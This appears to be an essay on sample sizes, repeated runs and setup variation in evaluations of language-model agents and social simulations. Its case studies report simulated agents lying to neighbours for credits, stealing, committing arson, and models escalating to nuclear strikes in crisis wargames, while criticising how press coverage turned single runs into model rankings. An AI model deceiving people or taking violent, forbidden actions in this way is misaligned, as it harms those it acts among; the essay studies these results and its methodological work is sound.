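Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model give the same answer every time, did not remove the variation. Qwen3-32B's scores still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Providers process requests in changing batches and on different hardware, which causes tiny rounding differences that sometimes change a token. In one task, two attempts at temperature zero were identical for the first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first attempt looked in a single file and failed, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the problem.

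Bjarnason and colleagues found a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes. They calculate that, with this much variation, detecting a two-point improvement takes nine passes per agent and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36, assuming 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate.

The nine-run standard does not carry over to simulations. Each pass averages the results of 500 tasks, which cancels out most of the luck, and nine passes contain 4,500 attempts. A simulation run normally yields one outcome. If communities collapse in 20% of runs, the standard deviation of that yes-or-no outcome is 40 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for a pass. Detecting a change from 20% to 22% would take about 6,500 runs per condition and cost roughly $260,000.

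The findings about temperature are more likely to transfer to simulations. A simulation is also a long chain of model calls, and it has more agents, so small differences in one agent's output can affect the others. One run at temperature zero therefore can't represent all the runs that the same setup could produce.

### Repeats are not new cases

Repeating a scenario gives better information about that scenario but none about scenarios the researchers did not try. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, show what happens when an analysis ignores this. They compare an original model with a compressed version on the same questions and look only at the questions where one succeeds and the other fails. If compression did no harm, each model should succeed on about half of these.

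Suppose the models disagree on ten questions and the original wins seven. That could easily be chance, with a one-sided *p*-value of 0.17. Suppose the researchers then repeat the test ten times at temperature zero and get the same answers every time. They have learned nothing new, but if they count every repeat as a new question, the original has won 70 out of 100 and the *p*-value falls to about 0.00004. Enough repeats would make it arbitrarily small. Kübler and colleagues therefore average the repeats for each question before testing across questions.

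The number of simulation runs needed depends on what the claim covers. Simulating one bank-run scenario 50 times gives 50 observations of that scenario, but only one of bank runs in general. How to divide a budget between repeating scenarios and adding new ones is a separate decision.

Real reports can leave it unclear whether a failure rate applies to prompts or to responses. Kaur discusses the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, which covered 328 harmful prompts with five responses to each. Anthropic reported that four prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal, which supports an estimate that about 1.2% of prompts can produce one. The card does not say how many of the 1,640 responses were bad, so it does not give the share of harmful responses, which is what a user would encounter.

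However, using the same cases in both conditions can save money. When two models agree on most questions, comparing them question by question removes the variation due to differences in question difficulty. In a typical example from Kübler and colleagues, this cuts the variance of the difference to about a fifth, so about a fifth as many questions would be enough. A simulation study can likewise give both conditions the same starting resources and personas. The saving will be smaller if most of the variation comes from chance during the run, which researchers cannot match between conditions.

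### A power calculation with prices

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) reports costs that bear on the choice between more repeats and more independent cases, though it studies the capability of single agents, not safety. A harness is the program around a model that manages its memory, tools and calls. Each model wrote its own harness for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, tried it on five games, and revised it twice. The researchers then scored every version from 0 to 100 on 20 other games.

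A lineage is one complete sequence of building and revising. It involves 75 game evaluations but counts as one observation, because every later version descends from the same first attempt. The 27 lineages improved by 2.8 points on average, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 7.4, so the revisions may not have helped. The improvements varied so widely (standard deviation 11.9 points) that 27 lineages were enough to reliably detect only an average change of about 6.5 points or more.

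A lineage cost $671 on average. The table shows how many would give 80% power.

| Average gain to detect | Lineages needed | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 14 | $9,400 |
| 5 points | 47 | $31,500 |
| 3 points | 126 | $85,000 |

The alternative was to keep the same 27 lineages and score every version ten times instead of once, which would have added about $145,000. When Lehmann and Vahdati scored one finished harness ten times, the standard deviation was only 4 points, so most of the variation seemed to come from differences between lineages. If the other harnesses vary as little, even unlimited repeats would lower the smallest detectable gain only from about 6.5 points to 5.9. But if the standard deviation is typically 8 points, unlimited repeats would lower the detectable gain to about 2.1, and paying for repeats would make much more sense. A small pilot that measures variation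 both between lineages and between repeated scores can therefore save more than it costs.

### Stopping early

Fixing the number of runs in advance wastes money when the answer becomes clear halfway through. Checking the results as they come in and stopping once the difference is significant can avoid this waste, but each check adds another chance of a false positive. With five evenly spaced checks at the usual 5% threshold, the overall risk of a false positive rises to about 14%.

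Sequential tests correct for this by setting a stricter threshold at each check. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from clinical trials, the Pocock boundary, which applies the same strict threshold every time. For five checks, a threshold of about 1.6% keeps the overall risk at 5%. The comparison between 10% and 20% would then need up to about 241 runs per condition instead of 196, which raises the maximum total cost from $7,840 to $9,640. If the difference is larger than expected, though, the study could end at the first check, after 48 runs per condition and $1,920. Checking after blocks of runs also lets researchers run each block in parallel.

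Arviv and colleagues tested the method on stored results from 206 models that answer questions about images. When two models differed by more than two points, stopping early usually saved at least 60% of the work. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the full benchmark. The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) reports the same limit for sequential methods in general. Researchers can also decide in advance to stop a comparison once a difference large enough to matter has become unlikely.

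A tool from the UK AI Security Institute, described in *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), ends testing once the estimate is as precise as the user has asked for. In nine trials on benchmark questions with a target of ±2.5 percentage points, it cut the number of responses by 57% to 97% and changed no score by more than 2.2 points. The tool controls the precision of the estimate but not the risk of falsely declaring two models different, so it does not replace a sequential test for comparisons.

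Precision rules are riskier for rare events, because a short series of zeros can make an estimate look very precise. Pilditch's tool therefore becomes five times stricter when the measured rate falls below 1%. None of the nine main trials had a rate that low, although a separate analysis covers such rates. A margin of 2.5 points would be too wide to support a claim that failures occur in fewer than 1% of runs.

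A simpler plan for that claim is to commit to 300 runs, stop at the first failure, and accept the system only if none of them fails. Stopping early cannot make a pass more likely, so a system that fails in 1% of runs or more still has at most a 5% chance of acceptance. Rejecting a system that fails in 10% of runs takes ten runs on average and costs about $200, while testing a system that never fails costs the full $6,000.

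## What can be concluded when each model gets one run or a handful?

A single run can prove that an outcome is possible in a particular setup, but it gives almost no information about how often the outcome occurs and is a poor basis for ranking models. In Emergence World, a 2026 study, five simulated towns ended very differently, and press reports turned the result into a ranking of AI products. Payne's nuclear-crisis study, also from 2026, has 21 games, but almost every combination of players and scenario occurs only once.

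### Five towns, one published run each

In May 2026, Emergence AI, a New York company that sells AI agents to businesses, released *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), a study of a simulated town with more than 40 locations and ten residents. Each resident is an agent with a role, such as scientist or conflict mediator, and more than 120 actions to choose from. Agents lose energy constantly and die if it reaches zero. Recharging costs credits, which agents earn by convincing their neighbours that their work deserves a grant. They can also give credits away or steal them. With 70% support, they can pass laws or remove a resident. The rules forbid violence, theft and arson, but the software lets agents do all three.

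A different model ran all ten agents in each of four towns, and the four models shared the roles in the fifth. Everything else was the same, and each run lasted 15 days. The crime counts below cover punches, thefts and arson, and come from Emergence AI's announcement, *Emergence World*. The last column gives the lies that Akkil and colleagues confirmed against the town's records.

| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed lies |
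|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 352 | 12 |
| GPT-5-mini | None (all dead within 7 days) | 2 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | None (all dead within 4 days) | 183 | 4 |

Which town looks safest depends on the measure. Claude's agents committed no crimes but told the most confirmed lies, usually by begging several neighbours for credits when the agents still had some. The lie count is uncertain because one lie told to five neighbours counts five times, and all of the Claude town's flagged statements came from about six episodes. Grok's agents also had only four days in which to lie. The crime totals are uncertain too, since the announcement gives 352 for the mixed town while the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237.

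Akkil and colleagues say that they ran each configuration several times, and that the numbers varied but the overall pattern did not. They show one "representative" run per town, do not say how many others they ran, and state that the results do not rank models. They chose "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" versions to save money, and say that the flagship models might behave differently. The Grok agents used a version without reasoning. Claude Sonnet is Anthropic's middle tier, not its smallest, so using cheaper models may not have weakened every company's entry equally.

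### How the towns became a ranking

Angelo's Fortune article, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (2026), had a headline that called Claude "the safest" and said Grok "went extinct". The article first identified the towns only as Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, and gave the model versions further down. It mentioned neither the repeats nor the warning against rankings. Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society* also gave the versions, but joked that total collapse would follow if Elon Musk's bot ruled the world. Readers could easily take either article as a judgment of a company's whole range of models.

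The study then entered a database of AI harms run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which uses AI to summarise and classify news reports. The OECD's *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* classes the event as an AI incident rather than a hazard and lists the type of harm as "Physical (death)", although nobody was hurt. The entry also credits Gemini with maintaining order, although Gemini's town had the most crimes. It carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views. A separate entry, the OECD's *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026), covers the same study, so anyone who counts entries to track AI harm could count one simulation twice.

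Later versions of the story also gave a cause for the crimes. In September, Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reported the researchers as saying that the models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. The Grok town's log is hard to reconcile with that explanation, since its agents were punching, threatening and robbing one another within 90 minutes, and five of the ten had broken the rules by the end of the first day. A forum post was titled *ai agents inevitably commit crimes in simulated worlds*, though one of the five towns had no crimes. The story was still circulating in late November, when Yetman (2026) retold it for a general audience in *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision*.

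Emergence drew a stronger conclusion than its disclaimers allow. In its announcement, the company says the findings are not causal claims about the models, but then argues that future AI systems need "formally verified safety architectures", safeguards that block any action failing mathematically precise conditions. Satya Nitta, the chief executive, told Verdict that no amount of model-level guardrails would keep such systems predictable over time. Emergence sells this kind of safeguard, as Gizmodo pointed out.

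That commercial interest does not make the argument wrong. A program that blocks arson will prevent arson in the simulation. But the experiment did not compare towns with and without the proposed safeguard, so it did not test whether the safeguard works. Akkil and colleagues base much of their case on earlier theoretical work about the limits of training and filtering, which does not depend on the results from the five towns. Those results also point to a gap in the safeguard, because the lies in the Claude town were told in ordinary conversation and a check on dangerous actions would not have stopped them.

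### Do consistent repeats settle the matter?

The best defence of Akkil and colleagues' small number of runs is that repeated runs of the same model agreed and the differences between models were very large. If one model's town dies out in every run and another's never does, a researcher doesn't need hundreds of runs to see that the models differ.

The strength of this defence depends on the missing number of runs per model, *k*. If all *k* runs avoid collapse, the 95% upper confidence bound on the model's collapse rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*). If all *k* runs end in collapse, the 95% lower bound is 0.05^(1/*k*).

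| Runs of each model | Collapse rate if every run collapses | Collapse rate if no run collapses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least 5% | At most 95% |
| 3 | At least 37% | At most 63% |
| 5 | At least 55% | At most 45% |
| 10 | At least 74% | At most 26% |

With one run each, the two models could easily have the same collapse rate, but with five runs each, the ranges for their collapse rates no longer overlap. Akkil and colleagues report only "several" runs, which could mean three or ten, and leaving out the exact count makes their repeats much less useful.

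The claim that runs were "consistent" also needs checking, because the researchers sorted the towns into types themselves, using written definitions, and had not yet reported whether other raters would agree. Their labels do not always follow the definitions. A town counts as collapsed if fewer than half of its original agents are still active before the 15 days are up. The GPT-5-mini and mixed towns both meet that test, yet only Grok's town received the label. The researchers labeled GPT-5-mini's town "dysfunction without governance", a category that requires an intact population, although every agent had died. With categories this loose, two rather different runs could receive the same label. The researchers released logs only for the representative runs, so outsiders can't check the others.

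More repeats would probably have been expensive. The five published runs contain 70,489 actions. Assuming one model call per action and 20,000 input tokens per call, one set of five towns would cost about $5,600 for input tokens on Claude Opus 5.5 without caching, and five sets would cost about $28,000. Cheaper models and caching would greatly reduce these costs. But reporting how many runs had already been made would not have added to the cost.

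### One town, two arsonists

Akkil and colleagues claim that agents pick up bad behaviour from their neighbours, an effect they call normative drift. Claude agents committed no crimes among themselves, but one of them, Kade, broke the rules three times in the mixed town. They conclude that an agent's safety depends partly on the agents around it.

The counts alone are weak evidence for this. Kade committed three violations in 4,122 actions in the mixed town, a rate of about 0.07%. The agent with the same name and role took 1,826 actions in the Claude town. At the mixed-town rate, it would commit 1.3 violations on average, and about a quarter of the time it would commit none by chance. Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats the three violations as separate events when they all belong to a single quarrel, in which Kade threatened an agent named Flora and stole from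 it twice.

The log of the quarrel is better evidence than the rate. Flora had burned down Kade's home twice, and Kade mentioned this in the threat, so the run shows that a Claude agent can steal in retaliation. The broader claim that Claude agents gradually absorb the norms of a rough neighbourhood would need a different test.

The mixed town's crime figures have a similar problem. Gemini ran three of the ten agents. Two of them, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations in the paper's breakdown, while the third committed three and was almost as law-abiding as the Claude agents. Flora and Mira were also partners, and Verdict reports that one of them voted to remove both after they had turned to arson. Because their crimes were linked, the 216 violations are closer to one observation of Gemini than to 216 independent ones.

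Akkil and colleagues argue that the differences come from the model and not the role, because the agent in Kade's role broke the rules far more often in the Grok town (3.6% of actions) than in the mixed town. But the agent's neighbours differed between the two towns as well as its model. The mixed town also had only one assignment of models to roles. Rotating the models through the roles over several runs would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the role.

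### What Payne's 95% counts

In Payne's study, tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games, which must be 20 of the 21. In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played against itself, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

The 95% figure counts games in which at least one player reached 450 on the game's escalation ladder, which runs from −95 to 1,000. At 450, a player carries out a limited nuclear strike, but the steps at 850 and 950 are only threats against cities, and they count too. Payne mentions three occasions when a player made such a threat though no one had crossed the nuclear threshold. If no one fired a nuclear weapon later in those games, the share with actual nuclear use is below 95%.

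Some of the escalation also came from the simulation rather than the models. In 86% of the games, the software imitated an accident at least once by replacing a player's choice with one up to three steps more violent. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident replaced a less violent choice. Gemini's one all-out attack was deliberate.

For 20 games out of 21, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 76% to 99.9%. Even at the bottom of that range, about three-quarters of such games would reach that level, so the small number of games is not a serious objection to this finding. There is greater uncertainty about which games the figure describes, because the interval treats the 21 games as a random sample, but Payne chose the seven scenarios, and several of them push hard towards escalation. In one, the players read that success "requires decisive nuclear action",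 and in another that all options must be considered when a nation faces annihilation. The result applies to these models under prompts like these and is not a rate for crises in general.

### Models, deadlines and scenarios

Twenty-one games are much less informative about the differences between models. Claude won 8 of its 12 games against other models (95% interval for the win rate: 35% to 90%), GPT-5.2 won 6 (21% to 79%) and Gemini won 4 (10% to 65%). The intervals overlap so much that the ranking could well change in another tournament.

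The models also played under different conditions. Some scenarios had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the others were open-ended with a 40-turn limit. Payne lists 14 games per model, counting a model's game against itself twice, once for each side.

| Model | Open-ended games | Deadline games | Open-ended wins against rivals | Deadline wins against rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
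| Gemini 3 Flash | 4 | 10 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 8 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The uneven spread of games affects the overall scores. GPT-5.2 did well under deadlines and played more of those games, which raised its overall win rate to 50%. If both conditions counted equally, its rate would fall to 38%, not far above Gemini's 31%, while Claude's would stay at 67%.

A win rate also depends on the opponent's behaviour. Claude won far less often under deadlines, but it hardly changed how it played. Its average level of escalation was 187 in open-ended games and 198 in deadline games, while GPT-5.2's rose from 78 to 200. Claude's losses under deadlines may therefore be due more to GPT-5.2's behaviour than to Claude's own.

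GPT-5.2 is the clearest case of a difference large enough to show up in a handful of games. It reached 450 in all eight of its deadline games but in only one of its five open-ended games, counting its game against itself once. If it were equally likely to reach 450 in both kinds of game, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but other differences between the scenarios could still explain the result. No scenario in Payne's list of games appears both with and without a deadline. The deadline scenarios include a feared first strike, a threat to overthrow the government and a military standoff, while the open-ended ones concern alliances and shifts in power. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario, but argues that the models behaved consistently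 enough across scenarios to make the deadline the better explanation.

One scenario, a race for mineral deposits, does support that argument. Its prompt does not mention nuclear weapons, and whoever holds more territory after 15 turns wins everything. GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons in both of its games, and on the last turn of one it wrote that there was "no future turn to recover". This fits a deadline effect well, but there were only two games, and the winner-takes-all rule could have had the same effect. Comparisons between models are more reliable within one condition, though dividing the results that way leaves few games to compare. The results cannot separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenarios' content.

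Payne writes that 21 games were enough to identify major patterns but not to give robust statistical confidence in every finding. He does not say he stopped there because of cost, and cost would not be a strong reason, since games this small are cheap at current prices.

### Existence claims and rate claims

One run is enough to establish an existence claim, such as "a Claude agent can steal from a neighbour that burned down its home", and to refute the claim that this never happens. It is not enough to establish a rate claim, such as "Claude agents steal in 5% of runs". Payne's games likewise show that a model which seems restrained in one set of scenarios can choose nuclear strikes in another, which a developer who had tested only the gentler set would want to know.

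A claim that a behaviour occurred at least once depends more on an accurate record than on repeated runs. When Akkil and colleagues audited the 28 statements that a model had flagged as deception in the mixed town's logs, they could confirm only 12. Seven were not deception, and nine were impossible to check. Some of the study's false alarms were truthful accusations that a neighbour had committed theft or arson.

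The claim also has to describe the setup. Emergence World's prompts described punching or intimidating others as ways for agents to restore their influence, while also calling physical violence criminal. The conflict mediator's role description recommended physical confrontations. If an agent punches somebody in this town, that shows it will break a rule when the prompt also offers a reward for doing so. It does not show that the agent would become violent without such prompting.

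It is hard to estimate how often a failure happens from a single run. If researchers decide in advance to look for one kind of failure and it occurs in their only run, they can say with 95% confidence that it happens in at least 5% of runs. This no longer holds if they search the log afterwards for anything remarkable. Mira's vote for its own removal drew a lot of attention, but ten agents taking thousands of actions have many chances to do something strange. The run shows that such a vote is possible but not how often it happens, and selective publicity makes the frequency even harder to judge.

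A single run with a striking result is most useful for choosing the next experiment, which can be much smaller than the original. For example, researchers could test whether provocation leads Claude agents to steal by placing one in a small town with a scripted neighbour. The neighbour would burn down the agent's home in half of the runs and leave it alone in the other half.

A tournament of 28 games would be enough to address Payne's question about deadlines. GPT-5.2 could play the same opponent in all seven scenarios, twice with a deadline and twice without. Some prompts would need rewriting so that removing the deadline didn't change the stakes. With 14 games in each condition, the study would have a good chance of detecting a rise in nuclear use from 30% to 80%, which is a smaller change than the one Payne observed.

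## Is it better to buy more seeds or more versions of the setup?

When a claim covers more than one exact setup, it is usually better to run more versions a few times each, because extra seeds give no information about other versions. More seeds are better when the question concerns one fixed setup, such as a product whose prompt is final, or when the versions hardly differ.

### One persona in three layouts

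*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, May 2026) reports an experiment in which two copies of the same model played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each player chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each prompt described a strategic participant who wants to maximise its long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. The researchers wrote this persona as prose, as a bulleted list and as a table, and ran 30 seeds with each layout.

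Switching from prose to bullets lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points in GPT-5.2, about 77 in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek V3.2. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), an October follow-up, gives more detailed figures.

| Model | Bullets instead of prose | Table instead of prose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 points | −1.2 points |
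| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 points | −14.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 points | −36.0 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 points | −7.7 points |

GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with prose and 23.0% with bullets. A researcher who tested only one format would have reported either almost universal cooperation or widespread defection. Running another 300 seeds in the same format would have made them more confident without showing that the result depended on the format.

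The three texts differed slightly in wording. The list and the table make "Stay strategic and competitive" a separate instruction, while the prose mentions competitiveness only in passing. This difference can't explain GPT-5.2's result, because the table has nearly the same words as the list, yet cooperation stayed at 97% with the table. It could explain Gemini's result, since cooperation fell equally with the list and the table.

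Testing a single agent uses less compute, but it would have wrongly suggested that the table layout had a larger effect than bullets. Ye and colleagues also had each model play against four simple programs, such as one that always cooperates. In these games, GPT-5.2's cooperation shifted by an average of 27 points with bullets and 59 points with the table. When two agents played each other, bullets made the large difference and the table made almost none.

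### Changes that had little effect

Showing the history of the game as a table or a story, with or without summary statistics, changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by at most 6 points and had no significant effect on the other three models. Describing the choices in moral terms, as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other player, raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19 points compared with the standard description. The standard description must therefore have produced at most 81% cooperation, but the layout experiment produced 98% with the same prose persona. This may be because the two experiments worded the rules of the game differently.

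The second simulation was a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation. Over 15 rounds, active agents saw recent posts from their neighbours and could post, repost, reply or stay silent. Ye and colleagues measured whether the agents formed an echo chamber, in which agents interact mostly with others who share their views. When the starting network had slightly more links between like-minded agents, the share of interactions within the same opinion group rose from 46% to 54%. Giving the best-connected positions to supporters or opponents of regulation changed the strength of the echo chamber, but every arrangement produced one.

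In the May results for GPT-5.2, showing agents ten posts instead of five strengthened the echo chamber, but making agents active more often or letting them remember four rounds instead of two had no significant effect. In the October results, the number of posts no longer mattered for GPT-5.2, while more frequent activity strengthened the echo chamber in all four models and longer memory did so in three. The October analysis used a different statistical test, but this cannot fully explain the change, because the average effect of showing more posts on assortativity, a measure of how strongly agents favour their own group, itself fell from 0.030 to 0.001. A null result from one set of 30 seeds is therefore a weak reason to leave a setting out of later tests.

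Profile layout also mattered. When GPT-5.2's agents had prose profiles instead of bulleted ones, they chose the same type of action 99.7% of the time but directed it at the same agent only 55% of the time. Assortativity fell by 0.194, far more than it did with any change to activity, memory or feed size.

### Splitting a fixed budget

Let *B* be the variance between versions, which measures how far apart their true failure rates are, and let *W* be the variance between runs of the same version. A study with *V* versions and *R* runs of each estimates the average failure rate with

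variance = *B*/*V* + *W*/(*VR*)

More runs of each version shrink only the second term. If each version costs *c*ᵥ to prepare and each run costs *c*ᵣ, the study costs *V*(*c*ᵥ + *Rc*ᵣ). A budget of *C* therefore buys *C*/(*c*ᵥ + *Rc*ᵣ) versions, and substituting this for *V* gives

variance = (*B* + *W*/*R*)(*c*ᵥ + *Rc*ᵣ)/*C*

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on *R*: *Bc*ᵣ*R*, which grows with more runs per version, and *Wc*ᵥ/*R*, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of runs per version is

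*R* = √[(*W*/*B*) × (*c*ᵥ/*c*ᵣ)]

Suppose *B* is 0.04 and *W* is 0.16. These values fit a harmful outcome that occurs in about 28% of runs overall, where each version's rate typically differs from that average by 20 percentage points. If a new version and a run each cost $20 and the budget is $1,200, the formula gives two runs of each version.

| Versions | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error |
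|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 0.082 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 | 0.077 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 0.085 |
| 2 | 29 | 58 | 0.151 |
| 1 | 59 | 59 | 0.207 |

The plan with the most runs has the largest error. A 95% interval calculated from its 59 runs alone would have a margin of about 10 percentage points, but the true margin for the average across versions is about 41.

Anything from one to five runs per version works almost equally well here, so a rough guess at the variances is enough. The price of a new version matters more. If each one took $500 of a researcher's time to write and check, the formula would give ten runs per version, whereas one run of each would be best if new versions were free. *CyclicJudge* (2026) likewise recommends generating one response per scenario until the scenarios run out in tests of single models.

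When two conditions use the same versions, *B* measures how much the difference between their failure rates varies across versions. That difference may vary much less than the failure rate itself.

The formula also assumes that the versions are a random sample of the reasonable ones and that the average is what matters. Both assumptions can fail when one version behaves very differently from the rest. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, rebuilt a published game in which 24 agents meet in pairs and earn points for choosing the same letter. They ran eight versions with 20 seeds each, using about 32,000 model calls. The group settled on M in 35% of the baseline runs. Across six of the variants, the rate ranged from 30% to 55%, and these differences could easily be chance. The seventh variant addressed the model as a player instead of an outside observer predicting a player's choice,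 and all 20 of its runs settled on M.

The original paper did specify the observer's role, so this variant is a mistake that someone rebuilding the game could make, not an equally valid reading. Still, a researcher who picked three of the eight versions at random would miss it five times out of eight. Researchers need many versions to find such outliers, and should report the outliers separately because an average would hide them.

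### How much repeats can achieve

Unlimited repeats can reduce the variance by at most a factor of 1 + *W*/*B*. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this limit for single models writing code. Sixteen models attempted 99 recent programming problems five times with each of two prompts. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any model. On average, a model got the same result on all five attempts for about 80% of the problems, which left little chance variation to average out. When the intervals allowed for the choice of problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were too close to separate.

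Repeats could narrow the interval much more in simulations, where a run has more opportunities to go differently. In the $1,200 example, unlimited repeats of each version would narrow it by 55%. But the benefit can also be small. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98%, 23% and 97% of the time with the three persona layouts. Even if runs within each layout varied as much as those averages allow, unlimited repeats would narrow the interval for the average layout by only about 16%. Three layouts are too few for a reliable estimate, but the contrast with DeepSeek is clear. DeepSeek's results for different layouts were never more than 8 points apart, so testing more layouts would probably have added little.

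*Not Just RLHF* (2026) found a similar imbalance when it tested whether a model would give in to a jury of other models that backed a wrong answer. Three seeds gave rates of 76%, 78% and 80%. Naming the jurors instead of keeping them anonymous changed the rate by about 15 points.

More data from one setup can even make the reported uncertainty less accurate. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) studied model judges that compared pairs of chatbot answers. The 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt did reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the average across all judges and prompts only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around one setup's result.

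Varying the judge can therefore matter more than varying the wording. In Messing's safety data, which also came from single-model tests, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance and the wording of its prompt for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the original cost. Testing every combination of five prompts and three judges, with eight repeats, cut it by only another 5% at 120 times the original cost.

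Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs of each case, since a single run of each can't separate *B* from *W*. At the prices in the example, a pilot of ten versions with two runs each would cost $600.

### Testing combinations

Changing one feature of the setup at a time can miss what statisticians call interactions, such as a failure that occurs only when two features are present together. For example, agents might collude only if they can see a rival's prices and also change their own every period. A researcher who started with neither feature and added each one separately would find no collusion.

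Testing every combination finds interactions between choices, but each extra yes-or-no choice doubles the number of combinations, from 32 for five choices to 64 for the six in the letter game. Ye and colleagues tested three persona layouts, three descriptions of the game and four memory formats separately, which took ten conditions instead of the 36 needed to test every combination.

The cost depends heavily on whether each combination needs its own precise failure rate. As calculated earlier, telling a 10% failure rate from a 20% one takes 196 runs per condition. The table applies that figure to five choices at $20 a run.

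| Plan | Setups | Runs of each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline plus one change at a time | 6 | 196 | $23,520 |
| Every combination, measured separately | 32 | 196 | $125,440 |
| Every combination, pooled | 32 | 13 | $8,320 |
| Half the combinations, pooled | 16 | 25 | $8,000 |

Pooling means comparing all the runs that have a feature with all the runs that lack it. Every run counts towards all five comparisons, so these plans need fewer runs than changing one feature at a time. They measure each feature's average effect across the other settings, but don't give a precise failure rate for any single combination.

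The last plan is a fractional factorial design. Researchers choose the 16 combinations so that each feature is present in half of them and balanced against every other feature. In the table, this mainly saves the work of building 16 more setups, but it saves far more when runs are expensive. If one run costs $408, as in the uncached ten-agent example, running all 32 combinations once costs about $13,000, and running half of them costs about $6,500.

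The smaller design makes some explanations impossible to tell apart. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tested 16 of the 32 possible combinations of five ingredients, with two seeds each, to study how the ingredients affect the training of small language models. This design separates the effects of individual ingredients and pairs from one another, but it cannot distinguish the joint effect of a pair from the joint effect of the other three ingredients.

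With four choices, half the combinations is only eight, and the ambiguity is worse. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) used this design to test four components of a coding agent. The design can separate each component's own effect from the effects of pairs of components, but it can't separate all the pairs' effects from each other. In a pricing simulation, collusion that required visible prices and frequent changes could look exactly like collusion that required private messages and a long memory. Running some of the omitted combinations would show which pair was responsible.

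The effect of a change in setup can also depend on the model. Across the four models in the Prisoner's Dilemma, bullets lowered cooperation by an average of 47 points, but that average describes none of the models well. Results from a cheaper model therefore may not carry over to an expensive one. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found a similar problem in single-agent tests of five models on four benchmarks, each with four kinds of surrounding software. The largest source of variation was that different models did well on different benchmarks. The reliability of an overall safety score was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval from 0 to 0.88, which is too wide to tell whether such a score means anything.

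### Can a small laboratory afford this?

Ye and colleagues propose an audit scheme called TRAILS, which lists 13 kinds of choice that could affect a simulation. Eight concern its design, such as the model, the agents' memory and the network, and five concern only presentation, such as layout, wording and the order of instructions. Researchers state their claim, decide in advance which variations to test and how much the result may change, and then classify the claim as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation, or inconclusive. Ye and colleagues judge a claim that GPT-5.2 cooperates stably to be sensitive to implementation, because it depends on the layout of a persona, which should be irrelevant. They treat the echo chamber's dependence on the starting network as a limit on scope, since real networks differ too.

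One objection is that small laboratories can't afford such audits. With one alternative for each of the 13 kinds of choice, there would be 8,192 combinations. Changing the choices one at a time, with 30 seeds for each change and 30 for the baseline, would still take 420 runs per model, or $8,400 at $20 a run.

The objection is weak for small games. One Prisoner's Dilemma takes 20 model calls. If each call used 500 input tokens and 50 output tokens, 30 seeds of a new layout would cost less than $2 on Claude Opus 5.5, excluding reasoning tokens. The objection is stronger for long simulations, which can also be limited by time. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a single run of 1,000 periods took 48 to 72 hours, which limited the study to ten runs per condition. The number of model calls limited *Model Capacity Frontier* (2026), another social simulation study, to 16 configurations,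 a number chosen with a power calculation.

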